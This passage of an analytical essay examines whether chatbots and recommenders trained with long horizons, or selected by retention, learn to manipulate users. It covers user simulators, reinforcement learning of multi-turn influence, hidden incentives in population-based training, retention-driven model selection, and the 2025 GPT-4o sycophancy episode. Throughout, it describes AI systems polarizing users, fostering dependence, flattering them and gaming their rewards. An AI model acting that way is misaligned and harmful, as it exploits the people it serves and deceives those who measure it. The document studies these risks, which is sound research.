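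Some models err in the other direction. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Eight models played the posters and judged each reply in 3,016 pairs, where one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had worked on the real person, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that hadn't. People may sometimes have been persuaded without marking the reply, so the 75% figure could be somewhat too high. When the researchers asked the models to judge as outside observers instead, all eight became harder to persuade. The result of a horizon experiment could therefore depend on which model plays the user, or on how the researchers word its instructions.

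Many simulators have fixed tastes on purpose, because their designers want consistent users:

- In *PB-GRPO* (2026), the user's personality and hidden preferences stay the same for all eight rounds of a conversation.
- *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards its simulator for staying consistent with an assigned profile over a long dialogue.
- *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) limits the user's answers to a known list of preferences.
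- The user in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) has no long-term preferences at all.

These are sensible choices for testing whether an assistant can find out what someone wants. They become a problem only when researchers use the same simulators to study whether the assistant changes what that person wants. *BeliefShift* (2026) similarly criticizes existing chatbot tests for assuming that something a user said once stays true indefinitely.

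A better simulator would give users a state that can change and fit those changes to human data. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, have done this for beliefs within a single conversation. Their simulator represents related beliefs as a network of probabilities. It splits each message into arguments, adjusts the beliefs that each argument bears on, and has a language model write the reply. When a naive persuader tried to change the simulated users' beliefs, those of an ordinary language model moved 0.076 in the persuader's direction, while those of the network simulator moved 0.069 the other way. A language model rated how human the conversations seemed, giving the network simulator 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary model about 65. This approach could be extended to tastes and standards, but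 a simulated user's preferences could still change at the wrong speed even if its conversations look human.

### Whether a few gameable users are enough

A simulator may not have to resemble the average person to be informative. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to harm gameable users even when they made up only 2% of the population. If a few real people react like the simulated gameable users, training could teach a chatbot to exploit them, even if the simulator is unrealistic for everyone else.

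This is a good reply to the claim that simulated harms are irrelevant because most people are sensible. It is less helpful for judging the effect of horizon, because the gameable therapy users already wanted encouragement. A longer horizon adds influence only if some users change in response to the chatbot, rate it higher afterwards, and stay changed long enough for the higher ratings to outweigh any reward lost in changing them.

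People differ a lot in how easily they change their minds. Moore and colleagues asked people for their beliefs after each message in a debate with GPT-5 and sorted 84 of them into two groups. The beliefs of 44 people barely moved, while those of the other 40 moved more than ten times as far on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then partly drifted back. So people who change their minds this easily may be common, at least on topics like whether social media makes people stupid. But agreeing with a chatbot on such a topic doesn't guarantee higher ratings later, and the drift back reduces any gain.

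It also matters whether the chatbot can tell who is movable. In the five-turn example, a chatbot that can identify these users influences only them and breaks even after 15 turns, however rare they are. A chatbot that can't identify them pays the cost with everyone and gains only from the movable share, s. Influence then pays when

$$H > k\left(1+\frac{c}{sg}\right)$$

The break-even point is 505 turns when 2% of users are movable and 26 turns when 48% are, the share in Moore and colleagues' data. The reply therefore works for rare users only if something identifies them, as the notes about gullibility did in the 2024 study. Researchers could test this by running the horizon experiment with 2% movable users, with and without such clues. If the extra influence at 20 turns disappeared without the clues, rare users alone would not be enough to produce it at that horizon.

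A simulation can't establish that gameable users exist, but it could help describe them. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes an automated search for simulated customers who make an agent fail. The search penalized conversations in which a customer stopped pursuing her assigned goal or behaved implausibly. In one setting, the rate at which Gemini 3.8 Flash completed a task in all four attempts fell by 69%. A similar search could look for the most gameable users while rejecting any who changed faster than real people do, but researchers would need to know how fast real people change.

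### Data from people that would validate a simulator

The most useful data would come from following people for several months while they use a chatbot for ordinary purposes. Researchers could randomly assign them to chatbots that differ in some harmless way, such as how much detail they give, and have another group use no chatbot. Every few weeks, everyone would rate the same fixed set of replies. Since the replies never change, any change in the ratings would have to come from the people, and the group without a chatbot would show how much ratings drift without one. Some participants should rate the replies only at the start and the end, in case repeated rating changes their standards.

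The data should also include turn-by-turn reports, to show how many turns it takes to change someone; later ratings, to show how much reward the change brings; and ratings after a few weeks without the chatbot, to show how quickly the change fades. These three quantities determine the break-even horizon. Moore and colleagues' reports cover the first for beliefs, but each person took part in only one conversation, and most conversations had four turns.

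The study would have to be large for researchers to learn anything about rare users. If 2% of people are unusually easy to change, a sample of 84 has about an 18% chance of including none of them. Researchers would need 149 people for a 95% chance of including at least one, and 2,500 to expect 50.

Researchers could then fit the simulator to some of the participants and check whether it predicts how the others change, including how widely they vary. It should also predict the effect of a chatbot that wasn't in the data used to fit it, because training will produce chatbots that behave in new ways. A simulator that passed these tests could still be wrong about harmful changes such as dependence, which researchers can't ethically induce. To test its predictions about dependence, they would have to compare them with the histories of people who became dependent on a chatbot through ordinary use.

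## Whether reinforcement learning finds long influence strategies

Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under real-time reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is optimal at any horizon above two steps. That result follows from the scores alone, but a system in training isn't given the scores in advance. It learns from what it tries, and most ways of trying this strategy score badly.

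Over three steps, there are eight possible sequences of showing Bob conspiracy theories and doing nothing. Doing nothing throughout earns 30 points and showing them throughout earns 100. The other six sequences earn between −300 and 10. Suppose a very simple learner has one adjustable number, the probability p of showing a conspiracy theory at each step. Its average score is

$$30 - 550p + 620p^2$$

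which is lowest when p is about 0.44. If the learner starts below that, each small reduction in p raises its score, so training takes p to zero and leaves it there, with 30 points. If it starts above, training takes it to 100. The same strategy is optimal in both cases, but only one of the learners finds it.

A learner that can tell whether Bob has already converted has an easier task, because it can learn separately that once he has, giving him another conspiracy theory earns a reward of 100 and giving him nothing earns −100. Converting him at the first step then earns 100 in total, so it becomes worth doing even though it lowers the immediate reward. A chatbot is in roughly this position because it sees the conversation so far, but it still has to convert some people by accident before it can learn how to act once they have converted.

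*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* calls influence "learnable" if the system could raise its expected reward by changing the user's preferences. The paper says the system "exploits" this influence if, in at least one situation, the trained policy acts differently from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences.

### How often a strategy appears by chance

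Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. If a strategy needs k particular replies in a row, and an untrained chatbot gives each of them with probability p, the whole strategy appears in a fraction pᵏ of conversations. The result depends heavily on p and on whether the replies have to be consecutive:

| What the strategy needs | How often it appears |
|---|---|
| Five replies in a row, each with a 5% chance | 1 in 3.2 million conversations |
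| The same five in order, with other replies allowed in between, in a 20-turn conversation | 1 in 390 |
| Five in a row, with a 5% chance for the first and 50% for each of the others | 1 in 320 |
| Five in a row, each with a 50% chance | 1 in 32 |

With 5,000 conversations per round of training, the strategy in the top row would appear about once every 640 rounds, and the one in the bottom row about 156 times per round.

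The middle rows are probably closer to how language models behave. Their training text contains a lot of slow manipulation, and someone who manipulates once in a text tends to do it again, so one manipulative reply makes the next more likely. Models can also already persuade when instructed to, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. Exploration depends on how often an ordinary chatbot makes such moves without instructions.

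Safety training makes manipulative replies rarer, and the effect compounds when a strategy needs several of them. If each manipulative reply becomes ten times rarer, a strategy that needs five becomes 100,000 times rarer, assuming the replies are independent. This is a reason to worry less about long strategies than about single-turn ones, though it is a weaker reason the more such replies tend to occur together.

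Partial reward can remove the problem. If the first reply raises the total reward even when nothing follows it, a chatbot with p = 0.05 produces it in about one conversation in 20, and training makes it common. Training then makes the second reply common in the same way, and so on through the fifth. Each new reply occurs in about 5% of conversations when training starts to reinforce it, whereas without partial reward the full sequence of five would have to occur first, which happens in one conversation in 3.2 million.

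Making a useful kind of move more often doesn't always improve an agent's results, because timing matters too. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, studied agents that make bookings for simulated customers, and deleted some sentences from the customers' replies before the agent saw them. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask about five times as often after a deletion. With 40% of sentences deleted, however, the success rate rose by only 1.9 points for an untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for a trained one. When the researchers replayed conversations from the point where information had gone missing, one question at the right moment recovered far more than asking after every deletion. A slow influence strategy may depend just as much on the timing of each move.

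### Small effects, noisy ratings and short records

Even when a strategy occurs during training, the training algorithm has to detect that it worked. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues explain why this is hard for recommenders in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019). A user's satisfaction or interests can respond to recommendations over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Any one recommendation has a tiny effect on them, usually much smaller than the differences in immediate reward between items. The recommender also can't observe satisfaction directly, and clicks are a noisy sign of it.

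The team at Google illustrated this with a simulated user and two kinds of content. "Chocolate" gets more engagement now but lowers satisfaction, and "kale" gets less engagement now but raises it. The user engages more with both kinds when more satisfied. The best policy therefore recommends kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate once it is high enough, raising satisfaction first and then using it up to get more engagement. When the researchers added noise to the satisfaction readings and ran a standard learning method ten times, its estimates for the two kinds of content were almost the same except at the highest levels of satisfaction. The resulting policies were extremely poor, even though the problem had only two actions.

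Mladenov and colleagues propose making the recommender repeat each choice several times before it can switch, or penalizing it for switching. Suppose one serving of kale changes everything that follows by 0.1 points and ten servings change it by 1 point. If the noise stays the same, telling kale from chocolate takes about a hundredth as much data in the second case, because the data needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The method should work for any effect that builds up slowly. A company that adopted it to stop its recommender from annoying people would also make it easier for the recommender to learn that showing people something repeatedly makes them dependent.

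A further problem for chatbots is that most users don't say what they think of a reply. Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label almost 239,000 follow-up messages from real conversations with ChatGPT. It classed 14% as criticism, 1% as praise and 85% as neutral. A chatbot trained on what users say would therefore get clear feedback on fewer than one reply in six, and ratings that users don't state would have to be guessed.

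The records are also short. Those messages came from about 136,000 conversations, an average of fewer than two follow-ups each, so most of the conversations were too short to contain both five turns of preparation and the result. A developer could join a user's separate conversations, but a strategy that takes a month would then yield only one record per user per month. A large company would have millions of such records, but it couldn't return the same person to the same starting state to see what a different reply would have done.

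### Two simulated recommenders

In two early studies, recommenders trained on simulated users learned to change those users. Both studies removed most of the obstacles just described, which affects how far their results apply to real systems.

In the simulation from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a recommender makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 point per click. The recommender was trained on five users. One of them, the "strong left" user, starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their click rate for their own side is multiplied by a factor that averages more than 1, with the click rate capped at 75%.

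The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of each episode identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposite side, and after that it recommended what the newly polarized user wanted. It didn't try to shift the centrist, because the rules gave it no way to change her. It used the same three phases on users it hadn't encountered in training.

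Some made-up numbers show why this was fairly easy to learn. If the factor is always 1.1, showing one right-wing article at the start loses 0.3 expected clicks. But it raises the click rate for left-wing articles from 40% to 44%, which gains 0.04 expected clicks on each of the 29 remaining recommendations, or 1.16 in total. A single article therefore increases total clicks, so the recommender doesn't have to find a whole sequence by chance. Seven such articles bring the rate to its maximum, and the user then clicks about 18 times over the episode instead of 12.

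For their experiment, Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a learning method that stores a separate value for every situation, because it provably converges on the optimal policy. The deep learning methods that companies use have no such guarantee, and might have settled on a good policy that left users alone. The experiment therefore shows that polarizing these users is optimal and that an idealized learner learns to do so, but not how often a practical method would.

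A simple comparison policy, which recommended articles at random for ten steps and then recommended only the source that had done best, earned similar reward. The researchers take this as a warning, since training kept converging on the polarizing policy even though a safer one scored about as well. But about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so the comparison policy also polarizes users a little as a side effect, and some of its reward may come from that.

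In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to predict a recommender's influence before anyone deploys it. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences, then predicts the next choice from them using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. This method doesn't require observing the preferences. To test a new recommender, they let it pick some items, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the user's history and repeat.

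They then measure how far the resulting preferences, u, depart from a course that the designer considers safe:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here xₜ is the item the user chose at step t, and x·u is how engaging an item x is to someone with preferences u. D is large when the user engages with things that wouldn't have interested her if her preferences had followed a safe course. The paper uses two safe courses. In one, she keeps her initial preferences, and in the other, her preferences develop "naturally", which the researchers approximate with a recommender that picks at random. Penalizing both distances amounts to training on a weighted sum of engagement under her actual, initial and natural preferences.

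The test used simulated users and ten-step episodes. The researchers trained myopic recommenders (γ = 0) and long-horizon ones (γ = 0.99) with the same code, and got these total scores:

| Recommender | Engagement, actual preferences | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
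| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, and users ended up choosing things that their original selves would, on balance, not have liked. The myopic recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, but less far. This shows, about as directly as a simulation can, that training with a longer horizon can produce more influence. The penalty also worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss the paper calls slight even though it left the long-horizon recommender with less engagement than the ordinary myopic one.

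Much of this result was built into the simulation, which gave the recommender both a way to influence users and an incentive to do so. Training then found a policy that did it. Each simulated user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and users start near 130°. The researchers made users' choices more predictable near 80° and much more predictable near 270°, so a recommender can get the most engagement from someone at 270°. Users expect future recommendations to resemble recent ones, and shift towards preferences that the expected recommendations would satisfy. With random recommendations they mostly drift to 80°, but the long-horizon recommender drove them towards 270°. The researchers say they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive, and that some real settings may not be like this.

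The experiment's design also made learning easier. The recommender had six possible sets of items to show, its reward was the expected engagement rather than a single noisy click, and it received running estimates of the user's initial, current and natural preferences. According to the paper, these estimates speed up training without changing which policy is optimal. These simplifications are reasonable for testing a penalty, but hidden preferences and noisy clicks made the learner fail in the chocolate-and-kale problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training would overcome them.

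A second experiment gave a more worrying result than the headline numbers. The long-horizon recommender trained only on the network's simulated users and was then tested on the "real" ones. It still got more engagement than the myopic recommender (6.40 against 5.71), and it served users' initial preferences even worse than the version trained directly on the "real" users (−1.24 against −0.08). The network had learned from 7,500 ten-step records. A good predictive model of users can therefore replace the months of trial and error that would otherwise make slow influence hard to discover, and a company might build one for harmless reasons, including to check for influence. Real logs would be less helpful, because the experiment's records came from varied recommenders, half of which mostly behaved almost at random, and the network had the correct rule for how users choose.

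### How multi-turn training works in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods for training language models differ mainly in how they divide credit among the turns of a conversation.

A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each conversation gets a final reward R. Its credit is how far it beat the average of the group, μ, measured in standard deviations, σ:

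$$A = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Every turn of the conversation then gets the same credit. As Bao and colleagues point out, a turn that asks for a missing date gets as much as one that repeats a failed search. If four conversations earn 12, 10, 9 and 9 points, each turn in the first gets a credit of about 1.6, even if it made no difference. This averages out over enough conversations, because useless turns also occur in the bad ones. But the effect of one preparatory turn among 20 has to be picked out from the noise of the other 19. The method also needs repeated attempts from the same starting point, which are possible with a simulator but not with a real person.

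Bao and colleagues assign additional credit to individual turns. Before each action, their agent writes down what the task requires, what information is missing and what it has tried. Training compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation by how well things went afterwards. The discount factor is 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 turns. When customers left out information, the method raised a small model's success rate on one set of booking tasks from 72.0% to 76.8%. This 4.8-point gain is smaller than the 6.1-point spread among three runs of a single set-up elsewhere in the study, although the method also matched or beat GRPO at every level of missing information on those tasks. The team had earlier tried rewarding agents specifically for recovering lost information, but agents did this too rarely for the reward to change their behaviour.

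Another approach is to reward every turn, as Naous and colleagues do with the simulated user's own ratings. Phan and colleagues go further and give feedback on each token. After each reply, their simulated user produces a private thought and then a message. A "coach" model turns these into notes on how the agent could have anticipated the user's needs, and training bases the feedback on those notes. This method improved the agents' results with all nine simulated users in the evaluation.

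Developers can also train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come from a given point in a conversation. If the critic has learned from other conversations that users who depend on the chatbot give high ratings later, a reply that creates dependence gets credit before those ratings arrive. Bao and colleagues cite earlier methods of this kind, some of which give the critic information that the agent doesn't have. A critic that could see a simulated user's preference state would be especially good at detecting changes to it that increase later reward.

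All of these methods make it easier to find strategies whose reward comes late, whether they help the user or manipulate her. The results so far don't show that the methods have found strategies for influencing users. The customers in the booking and retail tasks have fixed goals, so the model had nothing to gain from trying to change what they want. The closest example of learned multi-turn influence is still the two-turn action-advice setting from 2024. The ten-turn runs from the same study were too unstable to support a conclusion.

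It is also hard to say at what length multi-turn training stops working. *PB-GRPO* uses eight-round conversations, for example, but an agent can complete a task over eight rounds without needing any reply to produce a reward much later. The important length for influence is the gap between the preparatory reply and the reward it produces, which a success rate on long tasks doesn't measure.

### Evidence from deployed recommenders

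Mladenov and colleagues cite two examples of people changing slowly in response to real systems. Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) varied the number and quality of the ads shown to users, and users' likelihood of clicking on ads rose or fell steadily over months. Wilhelm and colleagues (2018) made YouTube's recommendations more diverse, which produced similarly slow and persistent changes in engagement.

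In both cases, people chose the change and kept it in place long enough to measure its effect, which is the same idea as making a recommender repeat its choices. The effect of any single ad would have been too small to detect. These studies support the claim that slow influence on users exists and can affect a company's metrics, but not that reinforcement learning finds it one recommendation at a time. They also measured clicks and engagement, which can change even if what people want from YouTube, or from life, stays the same.

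The live tests of YouTube's REINFORCE recommender don't help much here, since they ran for days and didn't compare horizons. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Even if one of those tests had looked for a change in users' tastes and found none, the result would have been ambiguous. It could have meant that changing users' tastes wouldn't have increased the recommender's reward, or that it would have but training didn't discover how.

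### An experiment that would separate "optimal" from "found"

Researchers could remove that ambiguity by planting a strategy whose value they know. They would build a simulated user, fitted to data on how real people change, that becomes easier to please after five particular replies. Each reply would lower the user's rating at the time, and the gain would come only after all five. They would then train two copies of a chatbot with the same multi-turn method. One would start from the ordinary model, and the other would first be trained on a few hundred conversations that use the strategy.

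If the second copy kept using the strategy and earned more reward, influence would be optimal for this user. If the first copy never used it, training would have failed to find it. Repeating the comparison with GRPO, turn-level credit and a critic, at different values of p and k, would show how long a strategy each method can find.

The user should also respond to a harmless strategy that matches the manipulative one in number of steps, penalties, final reward and initial probability, such as asking five dull questions that lead to much better advice. If a chatbot learned only the harmless strategy, that would be good news, because something other than weak training, perhaps its safety training, would have kept it from manipulating the user. If it learned neither, the training method may simply be too weak, and a chatbot trained with a later method might learn both. If an ordinary chatbot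 learned the manipulative strategy from ratings alone, over ten or more turns and with no reward along the way, the difficulty of exploration would no longer be a reasonable safeguard to rely on.

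## Choosing models by retention and engagement

A company can reward slow influence even if none of its training runs would teach a model to use it. Suppose it trains eight versions of a chatbot on single-turn ratings, gives each version to a random group of users, and after a month releases the one whose users came back most. During training, no reply got credit for anything that happened after it was rated. But if one version makes people slightly more dependent, and dependent people come back more, the company may choose that version because of an effect that took weeks to build up.

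Outer selection means choosing among trained models or settings by a product measure, outside the training run. Companies usually compare versions with an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. A common measure is retention, the share of users still active after a certain number of days. The horizon of the selection is the length of the test, whatever horizon the training code uses.

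Outer selection avoids some of the obstacles that make slow influence hard for reinforcement learning to find. The company compares whole models, so the tiny effects of thousands of replies add up before anyone measures them, and nobody has to work out which reply brought a user back. However, the company learns very little from each test. Picking one model out of eight can strengthen a tendency that some of them already have, such as warmth or a reluctance to let conversations end, but it is very unlikely to produce a plan that requires five particular replies in a particular order.

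The argument for myopic training is about incentives within a training run, so it doesn't cover choices a product manager makes afterwards.

### How far selection can move a trait

If retention varies among the versions roughly along a bell curve, the best of eight lies on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose that a tendency to foster dependence has a correlation of 0.3 with retention. The expected amount of this trait in the winning version, in standard deviations above the mean, is

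$$\Delta = \rho \, i_n = 0.3 \times 1.42 \approx 0.43$$

where ρ is the correlation and iₙ is the expected lead of the best of n versions. After five releases the trait has moved about 2.1 standard deviations, so a typical model now fosters dependence more than about 98% of the original versions would have.

These figures are illustrative, and the total depends on the next eight versions inheriting the winner's trait and varying as much as the previous eight did. If the developers restart from the same base model each time and keep nothing from the winner, the trait never gets further than 0.43. If the new versions inherit half of the winner's lead, each release adds about 0.21.

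Noise also slows selection. If half of the measured variation in retention is due to chance, the trait's correlation with measured retention falls from 0.3 to 0.21, and each release moves the trait by 0.3 standard deviations. Testing more versions has a limited effect, since the best of 100 is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Selection also changes every other trait that correlates with retention. If usefulness has a correlation of 0.6, it rises by 0.85 standard deviations per release, twice as fast as dependence, and the company sees its product keep improving. If dependence annoys people and has a correlation of −0.3, selection reduces it. A company could measure dependence directly and reject any version above a limit, but it would then have to recognize the harm itself, which a short training horizon was supposed to make unnecessary.

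### Myopic learners in an outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an outer loop can undo the effect of a short horizon. They call it "auto-induced distributional shift" when a system changes the inputs it will receive later, as a recommender does when it changes its users. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the system wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would. They claim that changing the training procedure can reveal an incentive even when the performance measure stays the same.

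Two "unit tests" use problems so simple that a learner should act on any incentive it can detect. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but if the other number has a variance of 1, it removes an expected squared error of 1 then.

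In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor γ is 0, so only immediate reward counts and the agent should defect. Cooperation here counts as failure because the agent gives up reward now to get more later, as a chatbot would if it did so to change a user.

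Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Learners often failed when the population was large and T was small, even though each still had a myopic objective.

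The outer loop scored each learner only on the last step of the interval. This was enough to favor cooperators, because a learner's reward at that step depends on its earlier actions. A steady defector gains half a point once and then loses half a point at every step, so it drops below the cooperators. Similarly, a company that measured satisfaction only at the end of a month would still reward a chatbot for its effects on users during the month.

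More surprisingly, cooperation appeared even when T was 1, meaning that copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms and tested each separately. The first is that the outer loop has a longer horizon. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the sum of the last T rewards, agents cooperated only if T was greater than 1, which fits this explanation. The second is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation is correlated with good rewards.

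To isolate the correlation, one experiment used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with γ set to 0 and no outer loop. The agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It always defected without special starting conditions, so the result shows only that the problem can occur. Something similar could still affect a chatbot that learns from its own long-term users, because most of its data on flattery would come from people already used to being flattered.

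### Swapping environments, and a simulation where it failed

Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping" as a remedy. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. As long as there are more learners than steps in an interval, the outer loop scores each learner before it can return to an environment it has already acted in.

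In the unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers also built the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. In the original version, the outer loop selects among 20 networks by how accurately they predict clicks. As in the later version, users grow more interested in the topics they see. Each type of user visits more or less often depending on how much its members like the articles. A network can therefore become more accurate by predicting better, by making users' interests more predictable, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

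Over 20 paired runs, the outer loop raised accuracy faster. It also changed the user base and people's interests faster, and changed those interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, nearly all visitors usually belonged to one type.

A more accurate recommender changes people faster anyway, so the researchers also compared networks at the same accuracy. The outer loop produced less change than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. They take this to mean that only fairly good recommenders can benefit from changing their users. The pattern held as long as the population started out evenly mixed and the user base changed faster than individual interests.

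Some drift was certain because the researchers had built it into the simulation. They tested whether selection increases it, and in this simulation it did. The simulation is crude, though, and its outer loop acted every ten steps, far more often than any company releases a model.

Context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed when the outer loop was used, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies become less alike as their users change, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another.

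A company could try a version of context swapping by assigning each user to a different chatbot every day. If one chatbot made people dependent, the others would share the extra visits, so it would gain little in the comparison. But the others would also share the lost visits if it slowly drove people away, and the company could no longer detect slow benefits. A chatbot that remembers its users would also work less well if they switched every day.

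### Retention as a goal for recommenders and social chatbots

An early published example of choosing chatbots by retention comes from Chai, an app on which people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used a chatbot with 6 billion parameters that wrote four candidate replies each time. A reward model picked the one to send. The researchers trained reward models on signals that users give without being asked, such as whether they wrote back or pressed the button for a different reply. They then compared three of these models with no reward model at all over 30 days:

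| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each reward model scored one reply at a time, and the labels it learned from covered at most the next few messages. The researchers used retention only to compare finished systems. They usually screened reward models by conversation length over about 12 hours, then ran a month-long retention test on any that beat the previous best. The retention gains grew over the month, so a one-day test would have missed most of the difference.

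The margins of error on retention are 4 to 5 points, and a few of the paper's other figures are still placeholders. Irvine and colleagues assume that people stay because they enjoy the conversations. They didn't measure whether anyone's tastes, expectations or dependence had changed.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that includes retention in its training reward. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, already had models that predicted eight reactions to each video, such as watching for a long time or leaving a comment. The system learned how much weight to give each prediction so that users would come back sooner. Its objective adds up the gaps between visits, with a discount factor of 1 within a session and 0.95 between sessions, which gives an effective horizon of about 20 visits.

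In a simulator based on real logs, a simple version of the method gave an average gap between visits of 2.001 days when it counted only the next return, and 1.961 days with a discount factor of 0.9. In the live test, the full method increased how often people opened the app by 0.45%, daily users by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%, compared with an older way of setting the weights. The effects are small, but the researchers consider a 0.1% change in daily users statistically significant at this scale.

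The gap between the two groups kept growing for about 100 days. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the system learning. It could also mean that users were gradually changing, and the live test can't distinguish between these explanations. With only eight weights to adjust, the system had a much narrower range of possible strategies than a chatbot that can write anything.

Platforms still optimize for return visits. Pinterest's *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a way to rank search results by how likely people are to come back to something they saved, which may happen days or weeks later. It notes that quality, notifications and changes in what people want can all lead to a return, so the cause of a particular return is often unclear.

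Meta's social chatbots are a clear recent case of an outer loop around single-reply training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. The team can't train on these directly, so it trains reward models that score one reply at a time. The main one is trained on annotators' rankings of how engaging replies are. Others are trained on users' behaviour, including whether the user writes back within ten minutes. After each release, the team collects conversations with the new model, retrains the reward models and trains the next generation.

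Meta released eight of these generations to the public and tested each for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Each generation builds on data from its predecessor, so this process nearly meets the condition that later versions inherit a successful trait.

That doesn't show that the characters made people dependent. Over the same project, the share of instructions the model followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and a character that stays in its role is a better product. Nie and colleagues also removed comparisons where one reply was much longer or had many more emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour length or emojis in themselves. They could do this because both are easy to count. A tendency to foster dependence is much harder to measure, and a week is too short to observe most of its effects.

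### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and started restoring an earlier version the next day.

Users' approval had influenced this update in two places. The first was training, where OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

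The second was the choice of which version to release. OpenAI's small A/B tests measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results were good. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the model based on the users' reactions.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes this choice in more detail. Engineers made many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them down to a handful. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for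 ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

This case is outer selection, almost as in the eight-version example, and the winning version was more sycophantic. It doesn't show how much the return rate mattered, since users also preferred HH's replies directly. It also doesn't show that a longer horizon caused the sycophancy. The thumbs-up signal could have produced it on single turns, and according to the Times, OpenAI investigated and blamed too much weight on the exchanges that users liked.

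In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained the problem by saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This explanation has some merit, because many users complained within two days, as they might about clickbait. But if OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction by whether people return, the change could also reward a chatbot for making people need it.

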